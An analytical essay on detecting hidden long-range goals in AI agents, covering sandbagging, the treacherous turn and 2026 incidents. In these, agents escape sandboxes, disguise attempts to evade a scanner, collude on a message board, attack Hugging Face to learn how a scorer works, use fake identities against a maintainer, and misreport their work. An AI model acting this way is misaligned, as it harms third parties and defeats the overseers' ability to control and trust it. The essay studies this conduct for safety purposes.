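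The company could use the first score to see the change coming. It could assign the rebuilding to each new model as a test and record how far the model got. It would then know when the plan was becoming feasible, even if an agent with a hidden preference never attempted it on its own.

An agent could defeat this test by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Barkan and colleagues point out that aiming for a particular score requires self-knowledge. An overconfident agent would expect to pass every question it answered honestly, so it would deliberately fail too many others and score below its target. They think current models would miss by enough for evaluators to notice. That protection would weaken as models learned to predict their own success.

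Partial-credit and all-or-nothing scores don't measure whether an agent would attempt the rebuilding without being asked. Attempts could begin abruptly even if both scores rose smoothly, because an agent that follows the waiting rule starts only when its estimated chance of success passes a fixed level.

### What does good behaviour prove?

Bostrom's treacherous turn argument implies that a system which seems safe in every test may only be waiting for a chance to act differently. Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* compares this to the sceptical theists' argument that seemingly pointless suffering isn't evidence against God, because it may serve a purpose that people can't understand.

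Danaher accepts much of Bostrom's reasoning and doesn't claim that the danger is imaginary. He argues that refusing to infer safety from good behaviour has serious drawbacks. These may show that something is wrong with Bostrom's argument, or they may be a further reason for alarm. Either way, he thinks people who discuss superintelligence need clearer standards for calling something possible or probable.

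Suppose someone puts the chance that an agent has a hidden long-range goal at 10%, then sees no attempts to pursue it in a long series of tests. If an agent with such a goal would have made a visible attempt during the tests with 60% probability, the chance that this agent has one falls to about 4%. If such an agent would certainly have waited, the chance stays at 10% however many tests there are. OpenAI warns in its system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that Astra is reliable in all settings.

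The waiting rule answers part of Danaher's complaint, because it predicts when a waiting agent should act. An agent that holds back because failure would have serious consequences should try when the consequences seem minor. Evaluators could offer it a chance to save the old billing program when doing so appeared to risk nothing. If it declined, that would be some evidence against the preference, unless it had recognised the test. If it accepted but behaved well whenever it had more to lose, that would support the threshold view.

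The record of failed attempts could also help show whether such goals emerge gradually. If they do, we would see attempts that are unlikely to succeed, unrequested work on small parts of a larger plan, and failures that get further with each new model. The incidents of 2026 are an obvious place to look for these signs. If agents are waiting instead, attempts should be rare until agents are highly competent, and a large share of the first attempts should succeed.

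A fall in the number of attempts would be harder to interpret, since better training might have removed the goal, or agents might have learned to wait as they got better at judging their chances of success. Tests that let agents pursue the goal at little risk could help separate these explanations. If training had removed the goal, agents should ignore those opportunities as well. If they had only become more cautious, they should still take them, and their estimates of their own success should have become more accurate over the same period.

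## What have long-running agents done so far?

In 2026, several organisations reported that agents working for hours or days had done things nobody asked them to do. These reports offer a first test of whether unassigned goals would show up early in failed attempts or stay hidden until success was likely. The test works only if these agents had goals of their own, rather than simply taking their assigned tasks too far.

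### A model that didn't give up

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model built to work on its own for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old problem in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited internal use under monitoring, then paused access because the model misbehaved in ways that the usual pre-deployment tests had not caught.

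One example comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest METR used to test its expenditure horizon. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions ask for entries on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's instructions. Earlier models had given up on posting to GitHub, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment that should have kept it from posting there, and then submitted its entry. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

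In another task, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful private solutions, and it tried to get them. When an automatic scanner blocked its first attempt, it disguised the next one. It wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was trying to get around the scanner.

Both aims came from the model's current task, and neither concerned anything weeks ahead. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well during long runs, and that training them to remember kept them within their limits for longer. Forgetting may explain some of the misbehaviour, but it doesn't explain the disguised second attempt.

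OpenAI turned these failures into new tests and built a monitor that reviews whole runs instead of single actions, then restored limited access. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. The misbehaviour they missed included an attempt to shut down every process the model had permission to stop, which timed out before it took effect. By 20 July, several weeks after access resumed, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention.

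### What a short test would have shown

A model can behave well in short tests and badly in long runs without having a long-range goal. If an agent had a constant 1% chance of breaking its limits in each hour it runs, it would do so in 0.17% of ten-minute sessions, 8% of eight-hour runs and just over half of three-day runs.

Testers could make up for short sessions by running many of them, but only if a violation can happen within one session. A thousand ten-minute sessions add up to 167 hours, which would then be enough for an 81% chance of seeing at least one violation. If a violation takes an uninterrupted hour of work, as in the NanoGPT case, testers would see none. They might still see the agent begin an attempt, so they should look for unfinished attempts as well as successful ones.

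### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The table follows the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note for other agents in a shared software store | |
| 26 May | One reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw messages and internet access in late May |
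| 26 June | Some gained administrator rights over the store | |
| 4–5 July | Their heavy use of the store caused an outage | Opened a security incident and later rebuilt the store, which erased the messages |
| 8 July | Others set up a new message board | Had restarted its cybersecurity tests |
| 11 July | Hundreds attacked Hugging Face | |
| 19 July | Some gained administrator rights over an OpenAI research cluster | Began investigating after a security alert |

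OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the break-in public.

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another. Many ran for several days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 joined the attack.

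Impossible tasks seem to have driven much of this. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

According to Greenblatt, the agents took less than four hours to find a way to cheat that produced the flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. They spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI's version didn't have.

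The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 expressed interest in solutions or records of earlier attempts. For about 60, the main motive was to understand the scorer. AI agents did this classification, and Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check it carefully.

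These motives suggest that the agents were pursuing an assigned short-range task, but took it much further than OpenAI intended. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, similarly said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). However, many agents recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and this rarely stopped them.

### A project that outlived its agents

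Some agents also worked towards results they would never see. The agent that founded the July message board handed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The second agent then directed hundreds of others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced back to it.

Other agents risked their own scores to run experiments for the group. Some left behind scripts that would report on the scorer after their runs had ended. One reasoned that it would not see the result but that the information would help its peers. This is the closest example in the 2026 record to a beyond-episode goal, because the agent acted for an outcome that would come after its scored run.

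The goal may still have come from something like an instruction. OpenAI trains some agents to work in teams and believes this training led to the unauthorised communication. An agent trained this way may have treated another agent's message as an assignment. In addition, the group's purpose was to get passing scores within days. Only 21 of the 100 agents in the motive analysis mentioned helping their peers or the group.

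The message board unintentionally tested how well agents pursue an open-ended aim for several days. Nobody supervised the work on the board, whereas a person checked in daily during the ten-day project by Nijkamp and colleagues. Agents divided up the work, set up personal mailboxes and made rules for pausing one another's projects. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages.

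Wijk and colleagues think the group of agents reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. But the agents never managed to replace their test programs with easier ones, and they made overconfident, wrong predictions about when their machines would restart. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then went ahead because nobody had replied. Work on the board also slowed sharply after many agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same time on 12 July.

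Some of the agents' decisions resembled the waiting rule from the previous section. One agent considered tampering with its scoring but was already more than 90% sure it had the right flag. It estimated that tampering would help in less than 5% of cases and might have a risk of over 20%, so it dropped the plan. Agents recruiting volunteers for dangerous experiments often looked for agents with little budget left, which had less to lose.

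The risk these agents weighed was usually to their scores. Wijk and colleagues found that agents rarely reasoned about hiding from people, though they often reasoned about evading automatic checks. Agents can therefore apply something like the waiting rule, but there is little sign that these were waiting until people could no longer stop them.

### The UK tests

Later in July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

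| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several online identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real-world harm.

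AISI concluded that the agents were trying to complete the challenge it had set. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted.

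The misbehaviour took place between 25 and 28 July, so no agent continued it for more than four days. AISI had never seen an agent direct this kind of social engineering at real people. Its security team noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI does not yet know when the agents understood they were dealing with the real world, or how far they believed they were in a fictional test.

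The other five models' clean record is weak evidence that they are safer than GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that misbehaves in one run out of 35 has a 28% chance of completing 44 runs without misbehaving. At Mythos 5's rate, the chance would be about one in 30,000. These figures assume independent runs, but some of Mythos 5's nine runs may have copied an earlier one, because one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts and later agents found and followed them.

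### The model OpenAI didn't release

On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended to exceed its authorised tasks without checking back with the user. In some tests, it also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Press reports of the decision don't include run lengths or describe any aim beyond the tasks OpenAI had set.

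According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had also improved in one respect, showing less "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task gets hard. Companies want this persistence in an agent that works for days, but it also gives the agent more time to find methods its developers would forbid.

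More capable models don't always overreach more. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, the version before GPT-6.1, received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the older GPT-5.6 Sol. But Transformer points out that Astra can detect when it is being evaluated, so it is hard to tell whether the model is safe or behaved well because it detected the test.

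### Was it only poor containment?

A rival explanation is that the agents were much like earlier ones and people failed to contain them. OpenAI had not applied the safeguards from its public products to the ExploitGym runs. It later found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual scaffold and system prompt. OpenAI's current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

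Outside accounts emphasise similar failures. Axios reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments (*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). IANS points to significant gaps in monitoring and governance (*OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure*, 2026).

Weak containment partly explains why attempts reached the outside world, but not why agents made them. OpenAI's earlier models stopped when they ran into sandbox limits. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and under the same conditions in July, five of the seven models it tested took no unsanctioned action. Part of the 100-fold drop probably comes from better behaviour rather than stronger barriers, because a system prompt changes what a model tries to do.

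The two causes multiply. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents behind barriers that stop 90% of attempts to get out. If one agent in 1,000 makes an attempt, one will get out on average. If a more persistent model raises that rate to one in 50, an average of 20 will get out through the same barriers. The company could bring the number back to one by making the model as compliant as before, or by stopping 99.5% of attempts.

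Neither cause requires a new long-range goal. A hard or impossible task, a model that keeps trying and a weak barrier are enough to explain most of what happened. The main exception is the agents' work for one another, which aimed only days ahead.

### Early signs and a late discovery

OpenAI's training records support the view that misbehaviour grew gradually. When the company re-examined a training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face attack, it found that complex cheating and severe unauthorised communication had become more common as training went on. Training had also rewarded some of the cheating, which may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in July. At AISI, the most serious attempts failed, which is consistent with agents overestimating their chances.

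People had little time to react to these signs. The first note appeared 60 days before the attack on Hugging Face, and an OpenAI team saw related behaviour about six weeks before it. The overconfidence figures in the previous section implied a lead time of five to nine months. This suggests that the real warning period could be much shorter than those figures implied, though the comparison is loose because one successful attack doesn't show that such attempts usually succeed.

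Growing task horizons explain little of what changed in those 60 days, because a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows by less than half in that time. OpenAI was still training the model during much of this period, and agents were sharing what they learned.

About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack when one of them confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Participation then quickly rose above 90%. The discovery gave hundreds of agents a new opportunity at once, much as a company does when it lengthens every agent's sessions on the same day.

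The incidents are a poor test of whether agents would wait for better odds. An ExploitGym agent had to pass before its budget ran out, so it had little reason to delay an attempt. An agent with a goal months away could wait longer.

Outsiders cannot yet determine how the behaviour began. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigations to examine whether such misbehaviour emerges suddenly and whether particular training runs reinforce it. The agreement between OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues excluded the questions of how the behaviour arose in training and whether agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances.

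### Cases nobody saw

People noticed these agents because they caused an outage, sent unusual network traffic, used credentials in odd ways or posted in public. An agent that did a little unrequested work on a billing program each day might do none of these things. Rai reports that OpenAI was still reviewing what its newer models had done in tests and had warned that it might find more incidents. In one case already known, an experimental model accessed an Australian health system's database.

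The Hugging Face records don't show how common this behaviour is either. Wijk and colleagues worked mainly with transcripts that OpenAI had selected because the agents had used the message board. If OpenAI ran 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were 6% of them, and the selected transcripts are weak evidence about the rest.

About 7% of the selected transcripts contain command results that agents had faked, although the known examples were small and obvious tests. The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating, to read most of the material. They did not catch it lying, but they could not rule that out.

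An agent waiting to act would leave even less evidence. One of the investigators, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. OpenAI now trains its models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions, which should reduce the kind of overreach seen in July. But this training has no obvious effect on an agent like the one with the billing program, whose preference doesn't conflict with any task OpenAI scores.
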